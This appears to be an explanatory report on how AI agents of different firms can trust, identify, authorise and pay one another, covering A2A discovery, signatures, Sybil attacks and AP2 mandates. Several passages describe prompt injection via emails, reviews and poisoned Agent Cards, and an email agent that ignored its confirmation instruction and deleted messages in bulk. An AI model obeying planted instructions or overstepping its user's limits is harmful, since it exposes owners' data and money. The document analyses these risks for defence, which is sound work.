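# Agent-to-agent commerce: how AI services can trust each other when no human watches

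## The unwatched handoff and what can go wrong in it

Agent-to-agent commerce is trade in which AI agents run by different firms find, hire and pay one another. An agent here is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, including dealings with other services. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) counts software as part of the field once it can create or discharge obligations, for example by paying for data, routing an order or signing a transaction. A customer-service bot that can converse but cannot commit its owner to anything does not qualify.

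Every agent has a principal, the person or firm it acts for, and an operator, the person or firm that runs it. These are often the same, but they can differ. LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* borrows a comparison between two kinds of agent from the economics paper *The Coasean Singularity?*. A platform or retailer builds a "bowling-shoe" agent and lends it to the shopper, and has reason to make it favour the seller. A "bring-your-own" agent works for the shopper wherever she takes it, but she has to set it up.

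In a handoff, one operator's agent passes a task, data or money to another operator's agent, the counterparty in the deal. Often nobody is watching because, as *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) points out, agents deal with each other at a speed and scale beyond human oversight. A person could approve every step, but that would remove much of the reason for using agents.

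People use "agentic commerce" to mean several different things. The most familiar is an agent buying from an ordinary shop. The seller is usually an established business, and banks, merchants and card networks already have rules on refunds and fraud. Much of the new difficulty falls on the merchant, who has to answer three questions from *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (Birch, 2026): which agent placed the order, whom it acts for and whether that person told it to place the order. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer of Visa, told LaMontagne that firms are still negotiating whether and how the existing rules apply.

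A company may also have several of its own agents work together. It then controls both ends of each handoff and can read both sets of logs, and any bad result is a bug in its own systems for it to fix.

Deals between agents of different operators have neither support. The buyer cannot inspect the seller's software, the seller may gain from the buyer's mistake, and there may be no card network behind the payment. A technical standard that is adequate inside a company can therefore be weak outside it. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) makes this point about A2A, Google's protocol for letting agents describe themselves and exchange messages. A2A suits organisations that know the participants in advance and admit them from an approved list. Among strangers, the buyer has to rely on what the seller's agent declares about itself.

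### A labelling job for $200

In an invented example, firm A needs labels on 10,000 product reviews, and its agent hires firm B's agent to supply them for $200. Honest work costs B $120, including $50 that B's agent pays firm C's agent to label the foreign-language reviews. It would cost B only $20 to deliver plausible labels without properly reading the reviews. Acting on bad labels would later cost A $2,000.

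If an employee of A had bought the labels, she would have settled five questions, mostly without thinking of them as a procedure:

- Who is this? She would look B up, or ask a colleague who had used the firm before.
- May they deal? She knows her own spending limit, and she would want to hear from someone at B with authority to take the job.
- What was agreed? She would put in writing the categories, the deadline, the tolerable error rate and perhaps whether B may pass work on to others.
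- Was it delivered? She would open the file and read some of the reviews against their labels.
- Who pays if not? She would find out before sending $200 whether she could get it back, and whether B would answer for any of the later damage.

Without the employee, A has to get answers to these questions from software or go without. The fourth is especially hard to answer, because a file with 10,000 rows and a label in every row looks the same whether B spent $120 on it or $20.

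### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Economists separate two problems here. The first, hidden quality, exists before the deal, because the seller knows whether its product is any good and the buyer does not. George Akerlof described the consequences in his 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", with used cars as his example. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality, so buyers reduce their offers again. The market can shrink until only bad cars are for sale, or none at all.

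The labelling job shows how few bad sellers this takes. Suppose that good labels are worth exactly $200 to A, that sham labels are worth nothing and do $2,000 of damage, and that a share *q* of the sellers are shams. If A cannot tell them apart, the most it can sensibly offer is

200(1 − *q*) − 2,000*q* = 200 − 2,200*q*.

An honest seller needs at least $120, and A's offer drops below that once *q* passes about 3.6%. At 5%, A would offer $90, which is too low for an honest seller but still profitable for a seller with costs of $20. This threshold depends heavily on the later damage from bad labels. If they did no harm beyond the wasted payment, honest sellers would stay until about 40% of sellers were delivering shams.

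Hidden effort comes after the deal, and economists usually discuss it under the name of moral hazard. B may be perfectly able to label reviews well. What A cannot see is whether B bothers. Suppose A pays in advance and has no recourse, meaning no way to recover the money or to punish B afterwards:

| B's choice | B receives | B spends | B keeps | A's later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | $200 | $120 | $80 | $0 |
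| Sham work | $200 | $20 | $180 | $2,000 |

B earns $100 more by cheating, and A's later loss is twenty times that gain. If A foresees this, it will not pay in advance, and a trade that would have benefited both firms does not happen. Honest work becomes B's better choice only if cheating costs it more than $100 on average, whether through a certain loss of $101 or a one-in-ten chance of losing more than $1,000. Choosing a seller more carefully for a single trade would not change this, because a highly competent B has the same incentive to cheat.

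B faces the same risk with C. If C fakes the foreign-language labels, B may unknowingly deliver bad work to a buyer that doesn't know about C. Gong describes this as layered delegation, in which a firm relies on an agent that relies on a model, a data provider or another agent, so the old problem of monitoring one delegate extends to a whole chain.

### Faults that nobody chose

In both economic problems, the seller knows what it is doing. Akerlof's car dealer, for example, knows the car is bad. An agent built on a language model may overstate its skill without intending to, because such models produce confident falsehoods. Hu and Rong list this among several weaknesses that carry over into trade. Another is that the models tend to adapt to what the other side seems to want, so a patient counterparty can shift an agent's behaviour over a long exchange.

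Prompt injection is the weakness that matters most for handoffs. An attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. Stewart Gloster and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to pause the current task and send the mailbox password to an outside address. An agent that manages the inbox may take this for a request from its user and comply. They explain the exposure with programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": the agent can reach private data, reads content from strangers, and can send messages out.

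The labelling job fits that description well. B's agent has to read 10,000 reviews by strangers, any of whom could have slipped in a line telling the labeller to mark every review of one product as positive. A's agent, which can spend money, has to read whatever B's agent sends back. So the possible attackers include people who are not party to the deal. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her email agent to confirm before acting, but her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages in bulk.

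A financial penalty does little to stop faults like these as they happen, because the deposit that B, the operator, could lose has no effect on what a hijacked agent does. But the penalty can give B a reason to choose better software and guard it better.

### Six kinds of trust mechanism

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) observes that existing agent protocols address communication but not trust. Hu and Rong sort the available remedies into six models, according to what the trusting side relies on. The table applies each model to A's decision about B.

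| Model | What A would rely on | Where it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential about B, typically from an outside body | The issuer may be careless or compromised, and the credential may be out of date |
| Claim | B's own description of its agent and its skills | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what B's agent did or which program ran | It is costly, and someone must first state exactly what needs proving |
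| Stake | A deposit that B forfeits if it cheats | Somebody has to detect and judge the cheating |
| Reputation | Ratings from B's earlier customers | Ratings can be fake, newcomers have none, and a bad seller can return under a new name |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what either agent can do | Harm can still pass through the channels that remain open |

Briefs and claims mainly address hidden quality. A signature on a claim shows that the text arrived unaltered, but the text may still be false. Stake addresses hidden effort by putting B's own money at risk against the $100, and reputation can help somewhat with both problems. But there are known ways to get around each of these mechanisms. For example, a seller can behave well on many small jobs and then cheat on a large one. Hu and Rong describe versions of this tactic against both deposits and ratings.

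Proof can solve the problem for some work, such as a calculation whose answer a machine can check. It is harder to determine whether a sarcastic review counts as positive, so a proof might show that a particular program processed all 10,000 reviews without showing that the labels are right. Constraints can limit what B takes, since A can cap its own agent's spending at $200 and keep B's agent out of A's other systems. But they don't prevent the $2,000 loss, because it comes from the labels that A asked for.

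Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough, and the table alone seems to support this. They compared protocol designs and earlier research but did not test working agents. They find that the protocols of 2025 already mix the models. AP2, a payments standard from Google, PayPal and others, uses mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard with public registries for agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks, lets the counterparties decide whether to require any of the checks.

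They recommend matching the safeguards to the harm an action could do. Claims and credentials are enough for reading public data, while small reversible payments call for signed instructions and modest refundable deposits. For serious stakes, they want proofs or several independent checkers, with a deposit or insurance set to the worst-case loss. The labelling job fits this scale badly because its price makes it a small payment, but its worst case calls for about $2,000 of cover. B would have to find that cover for a job on which it makes $80, and plenty of honest sellers might decline on those terms.

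### How much of this commerce exists in late 2026

The large figures quoted for agent commerce are forecasts about shopping. McKinsey forecasts that agents could orchestrate up to $1 trillion of retail revenue by 2030, and LaMontagne repeats that figure.

The visible growth is also in shopping agents. According to Birch, who collects company statements, Meta told investors in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200, and that 10 million people in the United States had downloaded the app in 40 days. Visa announced live agent transactions in Europe in July with more than 30 banks and merchants, and Mastercard says that all its European card issuers can now support agent payments. These are the companies' own figures, and they cover downloads, partners and average purchase size, but not the total value of what agents bought. The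 seller in these purchases is normally a shop.

Many payments between machines leave a public record, which is better evidence than company statements. The main system is x402, a protocol incubated by Coinbase and Cloudflare. A program requests a paid resource, the server replies with a price, and the program signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar. A service called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee.

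Published totals for x402 differ enormously, mostly because analysts count different things. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* finds about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, across three blockchains and counting only known facilitators. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted figure of roughly $15 million in 109.6 million payments. It adds that a rival system, to which Visa contributed, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment with the same technical form. Almost all of the $2.6 billion it finds for August went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and agents accounted for less than 0.01% of the total.

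The most careful attempt to look behind the totals is by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. They examined 280 days of x402 on Base, the blockchain that carries most of it, up to 23 June 2026, and found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. They then traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went:

- 21.2% of the payments were fictitious. A wallet had paid itself, or the money had circled inside a closed group of wallets. Three wallets made 27.1 million payments almost entirely to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds.
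- 63.8% were internal, passing between wallets that a common funder or a similar trace links together. Some of this may be a legitimate platform's bookkeeping, but it is not evidence of independent customers.
- 15.0% reached someone outside any group that they could identify.

Faking a payment costs the faker almost nothing because the facilitator covers the fee, and the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $355,583. Ling and colleagues estimate the independent economy at between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service listed in the main public catalogue, and $20.3 million, which includes everything they could not show to be fictitious. They say that blockchain data cannot narrow this range. The lower part seems more likely, because the catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base lead to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 ever earned as much as $10.

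*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more optimistic view of more recent data. It counts 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers in the 30 days to early August 2026, and calls this an active market. Its method confirms that each payment took place but does not account for wallets under common control, so the true numbers of buyers and sellers may be far lower.

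None of these counts isolates deals between agents of different operators. A blockchain records wallets, and a wallet may belong to a person, an ordinary script or an agent, while the seller may be only a metered data feed. Staged trials such as Project Deal, in which agents bargained on people's behalf, show that such deals can happen but give little evidence of how often they do. The payments are also tiny, averaging 5.5 cents in the count by Jin and colleagues, so losing one matters little to a buyer. A's $200 is more than 3,600 times as large, and the whole month's recorded trade would pay for about 3,200 such jobs.

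## Finding another agent and establishing who runs it

Before A's agent can hire B's, it has to learn that B's agent exists, where to reach it and which company is responsible for it. Software now handles finding and reaching the agent reasonably well. A wallet address does not reveal its owner, and identifying the responsible company still depends on someone outside the deal having checked that company.

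### Discovery in A2A, step by step

The most widely backed method of discovery is A2A, the Google protocol that Hu and Rong thought better suited to known partners than to strangers. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that the final text of version 1.0 dates from 12 March 2026 and that the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. Ghumare counts more than 150 supporting organisations and warns that almost every guide from 2025 now gets details wrong.

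Suppose A's agent already knows B's web domain. It then goes through these steps:

1. It fetches B's Agent Card, a machine-readable file, from the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on B's domain. The card has to be public, because new customers have no login yet.
2. It reads the card. The card gives the agent's name, the organisation behind it, a list of skills with example requests, the login methods B accepts, and one or more addresses in B's order of preference. A's agent takes the first address whose technical format it can use.
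3. It verifies the signature on the card, if there is one and if A has switched the check on.
4. It logs in. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires B to authenticate every request, but A has to get its credentials by some route outside the protocol. Between strangers this is a real gap, since a person may first have to register A as B's customer. After logging in, A's agent may be able to fetch a longer card with skills that B keeps from the public.
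5. It sends a message describing the 10,000 reviews. B's agent either answers directly or opens a task, which has its own number and a state such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". The labelled file comes back attached to the task.

B's agent sets the state, so "completed" isn't evidence that the labels are good. A never sees B's model, tools, memory or plan, because the designers wanted agents built on different software to cooperate without revealing their internal workings to each other.

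B's agent can also pause the task and ask for further access, for instance to A's product catalogue. The pause does not authorise anything by itself. If A agrees, the credential should go directly to the agent that asked for it, because every agent in a chain can read a credential passed in the messages.

The skills on a card have no agreed meaning. One seller may write "sentiment labelling" and another "opinion tagging", and A2A has no rule for deciding whether these are the same service. A language model usually has to judge from the sellers' own descriptions. Ghumare compares the example requests on a card to product copy, so A's agent is choosing a supplier based partly on its advertising.

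### Where the first address comes from

These steps assumed that A knew B's domain. An agent may have the address before it starts work, or it may go looking in the middle of a task, as IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft survey of the field, points out. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes the internet's technical standards.)

A known domain is the safest starting point. If A has an old invoice from B with the domain on it, an impostor would have to take over that domain or trick A into using another. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* describes proposals to put a short entry in the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that software can find a company's agent from the company's domain alone. A developer can also write B's address directly into A's software. Neither method helps A find a seller whose domain or address it doesn't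 already have.

To find another agent, A needs a list. One option is a curated directory, where the curator decides which agents to include. The curator may be A's own purchasing department, an industry body or a marketplace that charges for entry, and A relies on how carefully it chooses. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* says that the protocol defines no standard way to query such directories, and Ghumare still lists this among the gaps in version 1.0. A firm that wants to search widely therefore has to build an index or buy one.

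Anyone can register in an open registry such as ERC-8004, and an entry there does not guarantee that a working service exists. Open registries offer the widest choice but the weakest evidence about sellers, so it would be sensible for A to use one only to find names, and then vet the seller by other means.

An attacker can also use the card itself. Ghumare reports two methods that the security firm Palo Alto Networks described. In "shadowing", the attacker copies a trusted seller's card and changes only the address to which buyers send work. In "context poisoning", the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or examples, which is prompt injection before the deal begins. A signature can expose the altered copy, but it doesn't help against hidden instructions in a card that the attacker wrote and signed.

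### From a signature to a company

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that B keeps secret and a public one that B publishes. B uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of the card, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If a single character of the card changes, the check fails.

The same card content can be formatted in different ways, so both sides must first convert the card to a standard form. They leave out the signature field and most default values, sort the remaining fields into a fixed order and remove the spacing. A's agent then uses an identifier in the signature to find the public key and checks the signature.

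Signing an agent card and checking its signature are both optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, a client that turns checking on will reject every unsigned card. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that an attacker could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature. The client also checks cards from a registry or a saved copy. Buyers who insist on signed cards may lose some honest sellers, because Lumar's *A2A agent card*, part of a commercial website audit, tells site owners that "unsigned cards are fine".

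According to the A2A specification, a signature lets the client verify that a card comes from the claimed provider, but this works only if the client already knows which key belongs to the provider. A card can give the web address of the public key used to check it, so a forger could write a card in B's name, sign it with the forger's own key and point to that key. The signature would still be valid. Ghumare is more accurate in saying that signing protects the card's integrity, and that the buyer has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

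Some software reports separately whether a signature is valid and whether the signer is allowed. JACS's *A2A Quickstart*, the manual for a tool that signs agents' work, explains how a signature can be valid even when the signer is not allowed. In the tool's strict setting, the signer must also be on the user's own list of allowed signers.

Something else must therefore connect the key to a company. A domain certificate does this only partly. The ordinary kind shows only that the applicant controls the domain, and anyone can get one free within minutes. A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like B's can get a certificate as valid as B's own. For other certificates, the issuing authority also checks company records, but software that checks only whether a certificate is valid will treat both kinds alike.

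Verifiable credentials can give A more evidence of who runs B's agent. An issuer signs a statement about B, B's agent presents it, and A checks the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer each time. The World Wide Web Consortium published version 2.0 of the common data format for these credentials in May 2025. One working example is the vLEI, from the foundation that manages the 20-character codes banks use to identify companies. The foundation accredits issuers, the issuers check a company and the people entitled to represent it, and those people can issue further credentials in the company's name. A can follow the signatures from B's agent back to the foundation and obtain B's registered name, which a court or debt collector would need.

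Firms that sell such checks often call them "know your agent", after the know-your-customer checks that banks run. They typically verify the company behind an agent and then issue a token or a directory entry. The term has no agreed meaning, so a "verified" agent may have a confirmed owner or may only have an account with the vendor. A would have to read the vendor's terms to find out which.

### How the seller recognises the buyer

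B has the same problem, since an unknown program is asking it to label 10,000 reviews. Websites have traditionally recognised programs by a name the program sends, which anyone can copy, or by lists of network addresses, which are little help in identifying who is renting a cloud machine.

Web Bot Auth replaces these with signed web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method. A's agent adds to each request a signature, a note of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address where A publishes its public keys. B fetches the key from that address and checks the signature. B can also treat the address as the agent's lasting name, since A can change its keys without changing the address.

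Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, say this proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon a name with a bad reputation and set up a new one, which is known as whitewashing. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the method for honest clients that want to be recognised.

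At minimum, the signature covers only the name of the site it is meant for. Anyone who obtains one such request can then attach its signature to a different order for the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. To protect the terms of a $200 order, A's agent must also sign a digest of the message's contents, but the scheme makes this optional.

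Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same technique, with Visa vouching for each agent. Visa vets the agent and then gives it its own key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The signed message shows whether the agent is requesting product details or making a purchase, and it can carry data about the shopper. It also includes a timestamp and a session number so that the merchant can spot a replayed message, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*. The merchant looks up the key in Visa's directory of approved agents, as Finextra's *Deep dive the role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* describes.

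Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says the protocol's check ensures that a request comes from a trustworthy source. More exactly, the check shows that the sender holds the key of an agent that Visa approved. For the labelling job, the protocol could help B recognise A's agent, but A would learn nothing about B, because the protocol was built for merchants receiving shoppers. An agent from a small developer that Visa has not approved would look to the merchant like any other unknown bot.

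Neither system proves that A's agent may spend A's money. That takes a separate signed mandate.

### Stolen keys and withdrawn credentials

A thief who copies A's private key can make signatures as valid as A's. The consequences depend on who vouched for the key and how quickly others learn of the theft.

| What the other side checks | Who vouches | What it establishes | After a theft or a mistake |
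|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on an Agent Card | Whoever holds the signing key | Nobody has altered the card since the holder signed it | The seller drops the key, and buyers have to notice |
| Domain certificate | A certificate authority | The server belongs to whoever controls the domain | The authority revokes it, or it runs out |
| Company credential | The issuer | A registered company stands behind the key | The issuer marks it as revoked, and the other side has to look |
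| Web Bot Auth signature | Whoever controls the address that lists the key | The request comes from the same source as earlier ones | The owner removes the key, but saved copies still work for a while |
| Trusted Agent Protocol signature | Visa | Visa approved this agent | Visa can take the agent out of its directory |

Web Bot Auth has no way to announce that a key is stolen. A can only delete the key from its published list and wait for each seller's saved copy to expire. Copies last one day in Meunier and Major's sample list, so a thief could keep placing orders in A's name for up to a day after the deletion. Sellers also have to keep their saved copies when the list is unreachable, since otherwise an outage at A would cancel all of A's keys everywhere. A thief who could also block access to the list might therefore keep using a stolen key for longer.

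Certificates and credentials can be revoked, but this only works if the other side checks. Many programs skip the check or rely on an old copy of the revocation data, which is one reason the industry has been shortening certificate lifetimes instead. Since March 2026, a new public web certificate can last at most 200 days. Revocation should be faster with Visa's central directory, because one deletion reaches every merchant that consults it. But a wrongful deletion would reach them just as fast, and could stop an honest agent from doing business for the day.

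Revoking a key also does little to settle disputes about earlier deals. Suppose a thief takes B's key on 1 October, B reports the theft on the 5th, and a signed agreement turns up dated 28 September. The signer writes the date, so the thief could have backdated the agreement. Without an independent record of when the agreement arrived, A and B cannot use the signature to settle whether B agreed to the deal.

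### Free identities and the Sybil attack

Another problem arises when A relies on how many agents agree, for example by asking several and going with the majority.

John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, analysed this in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. He was thinking of systems that protect a file or a calculation by spreading it over many remote computers. The protection is worthless if one party secretly runs them all. A participant who knows the others only through messages could try to tell them apart by setting each a task that uses up a computer's resources. Douceur proved how little this achieves:

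- If everybody has to do the task at the same moment, an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ⌊*ρ*⌋ participants (*ρ* rounded down to a whole number).
- If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can use the same computer again for each one, and the number of false identities has no limit.
- If newcomers get in once *q* existing members vouch for them, then *q* colluding members can admit as many false ones as they like.

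He concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

Suppose A sends each review to five labellers picked at random from an open registry and keeps the majority label. The registry holds 20 honest labellers. B adds 180 listings under different names, each with its own key, card and valid signature. B now runs 90% of the listings and has about a 99% chance of controlling at least three of the five picks. Asking nine labellers would raise B's chance of controlling the majority to about 99.9%. Adding labellers to the vote helps only while most of the registry is honest, and when identities are free, B can add enough listings to outnumber the honest ones.

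Charging for each identity changes this only if the price is high enough. If every listing needed its own domain at $10 a year, B's 180 listings would cost $1,800 a year, which is what B would keep from ten sham jobs at $180 each. Requiring proof of company registration would cost B more and put names on record. But one person can own many companies, so A would also have to check who owns them before counting them as separate.

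### IDs for AI systems, and the privacy objection

A company name may still be too coarse, because B might run thousands of copies of its agent at once, with different instructions and access. The 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*, by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one particular chat session. The paper compares this to aviation, where each Boeing 747 has its own identity and investigators can also look up what is known about other 747s.

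The ID would lead to information about the instance and the system behind it, including safety certifications, past incidents and whom to contact if it has to be shut down. If A found a bad batch of labels, it could ask B about the instance that made them and check whether the same instance had worked on other batches. Chan and co-authors think such IDs are most warranted where systems can do a lot of harm, such as in financial transactions.

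Under the proposal, someone would still have to vouch for the IDs. Much of the information would have to come from the company that deploys the agent, and an operator with something to hide could leave the ID off or invent one. IDs would therefore work best if banks, marketplaces and large buyers refused agents without them. This would give honest operators a reason to take part, but also give those institutions a say over who can trade.

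Showing the same ID at every handoff also raises a strong privacy objection, because the other parties can use it to combine their records of an agent. If A buys review labels from B, market data from another firm and translations from a third, the three could work out which product A is about to launch. If an agent shops for a person, the combined records could reveal that person's health or debts.

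Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a company or role, never a particular person, and advise against long-lived unique identifiers unless strictly necessary. However, their protocol is designed to let a site recognise the same agent again, and they say that an agent wishing to stay unidentified should not use it.

The usual reply is selective disclosure, in which an agent proves one fact about itself without showing the rest. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual proposal posted for discussion, applies it to Agent Cards because a standard card shows everyone all of an agent's capabilities and showing the same card everywhere makes tracking easy. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* recommends a simpler measure, which is to keep sensitive cards behind a login.

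In selective disclosure, the issuer adds a random string to each fact about A, such as its name, its country and its status as a registered company. It runs each combination through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse, and signs the list of fingerprints. A's agent later gives B the signed list, the one fact it wants to show and that fact's random string. B recomputes the fingerprint and finds it in the list, without learning the other facts.

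This answers the complaint about showing too much, but only part of the complaint about tracking. The signed list looks the same each time, so two sellers who compare records could still see that they dealt with the same buyer. The issuer can prevent this by giving A a batch of single-use credentials, which means more work for both. If B knows only that its customer is some registered company, it has nobody to pursue when the customer doesn't pay. The issuer would have to keep the name and release it in a dispute, so A's privacy would depend on the issuer.

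### When the identity is right and the deal still goes wrong

Suppose that all this machinery works, and A knows beyond doubt that it is dealing with B's agent. A can still lose its $2,000.

B's card may contain false claims. B could write that its agent labels reviews in 40 languages with 98% accuracy, and sign the card with its real key. The card would pass every check even if both figures were false. The signature would make it hard for B to deny later that it made the claims, but that only helps A if A notices the bad labels and has some way to hold B responsible.

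The model behind the key may also change. Say A tested B's agent on 500 reviews in September and was happy with the results. In October B switches to a cheaper model that often misreads sarcasm. The domain, key and company credential stay the same, so A's agent still treats B's agent as tested. The card has a version field, but B fills it in and may not update it. B may not even know about a change if it rents the model from a company that updates it without notice. A can repeat its test from time to time, or require notice of changes in the contract. Technical proof of which program ran could also reveal the switch.

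This case seems to merit more attention than it gets, because the ordinary rules of identity work against A. Web Bot Auth, for instance, deliberately keeps an agent's name constant when its keys change, so that sites don't have to start again with a partner they know. A constant name is mostly harmless with human suppliers, because a firm's staff rarely all change overnight, but changing one line in a settings file can replace whatever does an agent's work.

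Finally, B's agent may be genuine but manipulated. If it obeys an instruction planted in one of the reviews, the skewed labels still arrive under B's real signature. Similarly, A's agent might read a poisoned card and place an order that nobody at A wanted, and B would receive a properly signed request from a customer in good standing. A stricter identity check would only make B more confident in the bad order. A limit on what the agent can do, such as a spending cap that its model cannot change, can help.

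### What firms do in practice

Many firms do not yet use even the basic tools. An API key is a password for software. If several agents share one, the firm's records cannot show which of them acted, and the firm cannot block a misbehaving agent without blocking the others. In a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing such connections, about 46% of teams said their agents shared API keys, and only about 22% treated agents as having their own identities. A Cloud Security Alliance survey for the identity vendor Strata found that about 44% of respondents used fixed API keys for agents and about 35% used shared accounts.

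Measurements of spoofing mostly concern web crawlers. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found that about 6% of traffic carrying the names of 16 well-known AI crawlers and scrapers came from impostors. All three vendors sell a remedy for the problem they measured. The surveys mainly describe how firms run their own agents, and a crawler faking its name is a different problem from a supplier lying about who owns it. These numbers show that weak identification is common, but we can't use them to estimate how often a buyer like A would meet a false B.

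### The state of the standards

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along at the IETF. The working group aimed to have specifications ready by April 2026, but approved the first version of its main protocol draft only on 1 September. The draft expires in March 2027 unless the group renews or finishes it. A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let signing agents publish their identity, purpose and expected rate of requests in a common format. The proposal on selective disclosure for Agent Cards was due to expire on 1 September. Anyone can submit such drafts, and many never become standards.

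The US standards agency NIST began later, launching an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. That month its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The paper asked for comments on how existing login and access standards could serve agents, and focused on agents that companies run for themselves. Using those standards would help with the shared-password problem, but it would help less when two firms have never met.

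The OpenID Foundation, whose standards lie behind many "sign in with" buttons, described a similar limit in its October 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The paper found that current standards can handle agents within one organisation's own systems, but that how to handle agents that cross between organisations or pass their authority on to other agents was still largely unsolved. The foundation finished its specifications for issuing and presenting verifiable credentials in 2025, so the format for a company credential exists, but A and B would still have to agree on whose credentials they accept.

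## Proving that an agent may spend its owner's money

A signature on an order can prove to B that the order came from A's agent, but not that the agent may spend $200 of A's money. A trainee at A could likewise prove who she is with a company badge and still have no right to place an order. If B does the work and A then disowns the order, B has spent $120 on labels that nobody will pay for. A worries that its agent will commit it to purchases nobody approved.

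A signed mandate that limits what the agent may buy or pay is meant to settle both worries. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses such mandates. Its first version, from September 2025, dealt mainly with purchases that a person approves on the spot. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases with no person present (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). AP2 leaves other systems to decide which agents deserve trust. According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, the protocol should constrain an agent's behaviour even if the agent is untrustworthy.

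### A purchase with nobody present

AP2 was designed for shoppers, so in the labelling job a purchasing manager at A takes the shopper's place and B is the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds A's means of payment, and a payment processor collects the money for B. The manager reads and approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that all the parties trust to obtain her consent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model there. A manipulated model might otherwise show the manager one set of limits and have her sign another.

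There are two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. Each has an open form, which contains limits, and a closed form, which contains one actual order. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the sequence:

1. A's agent drafts the two open mandates. The manager reads them on the trusted surface and confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain the public key of A's agent, so no other agent can use them.
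2. The manager leaves. A's agent finds B and agrees an order, and B signs a record of the work and the price.
3. A's agent fills in the two closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash (a short fingerprint) of B's signed order, and each contains a hash of its open mandate. If anyone swaps the order or the limits, the hashes no longer match.
4. The agent sends both Payment Mandates, open and closed, to the credential provider. The provider compares the payment with the limits and, if it fits, issues a payment token for this order.
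5. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to B. B checks that the closed mandate matches the order it signed and that the order fits the limits in the open one.
6. B's payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to this order, and takes the payment.
7. The processor signs a Payment Receipt and B signs a Checkout Receipt. Each contains a hash of the closed mandate it answers.

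B has to run the comparisons in ordinary code, even if it uses a language model to deal with customers. AP2's *Agent Authorization* adds that software must treat any unrecognised limit as a failure.

| Document | Who signs it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The trusted surface, once the manager approves | A's agent, then B |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | A's agent | B |
| Open Payment Mandate | The trusted surface, once the manager approves | A's agent, then the credential provider, the payment processor and any card network |
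| Closed Payment Mandate | A's agent | The credential provider, the payment processor and any card network |
| Checkout Receipt | B | A's agent |
| Payment Receipt | The payment processor | A's agent, the credential provider and any card network |

This split protects A's privacy. The credential provider sees only a hash of the order, and B doesn't need to see A's spending limit. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, so if B processes its own payments, it may see the Payment Mandates and learn that A would have paid more. B would learn this too late to change the price of this order, but it could use the information to price the next one.

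The split also means that only B checks whether the goods are of the permitted kind. This is awkward when A and B are strangers, because A has reason to distrust B. The credential provider independently checks the amount and the payee, but it can't tell one kind of goods from another. If B skipped its check, it might still get paid, and A would find out only by comparing the documents afterwards.

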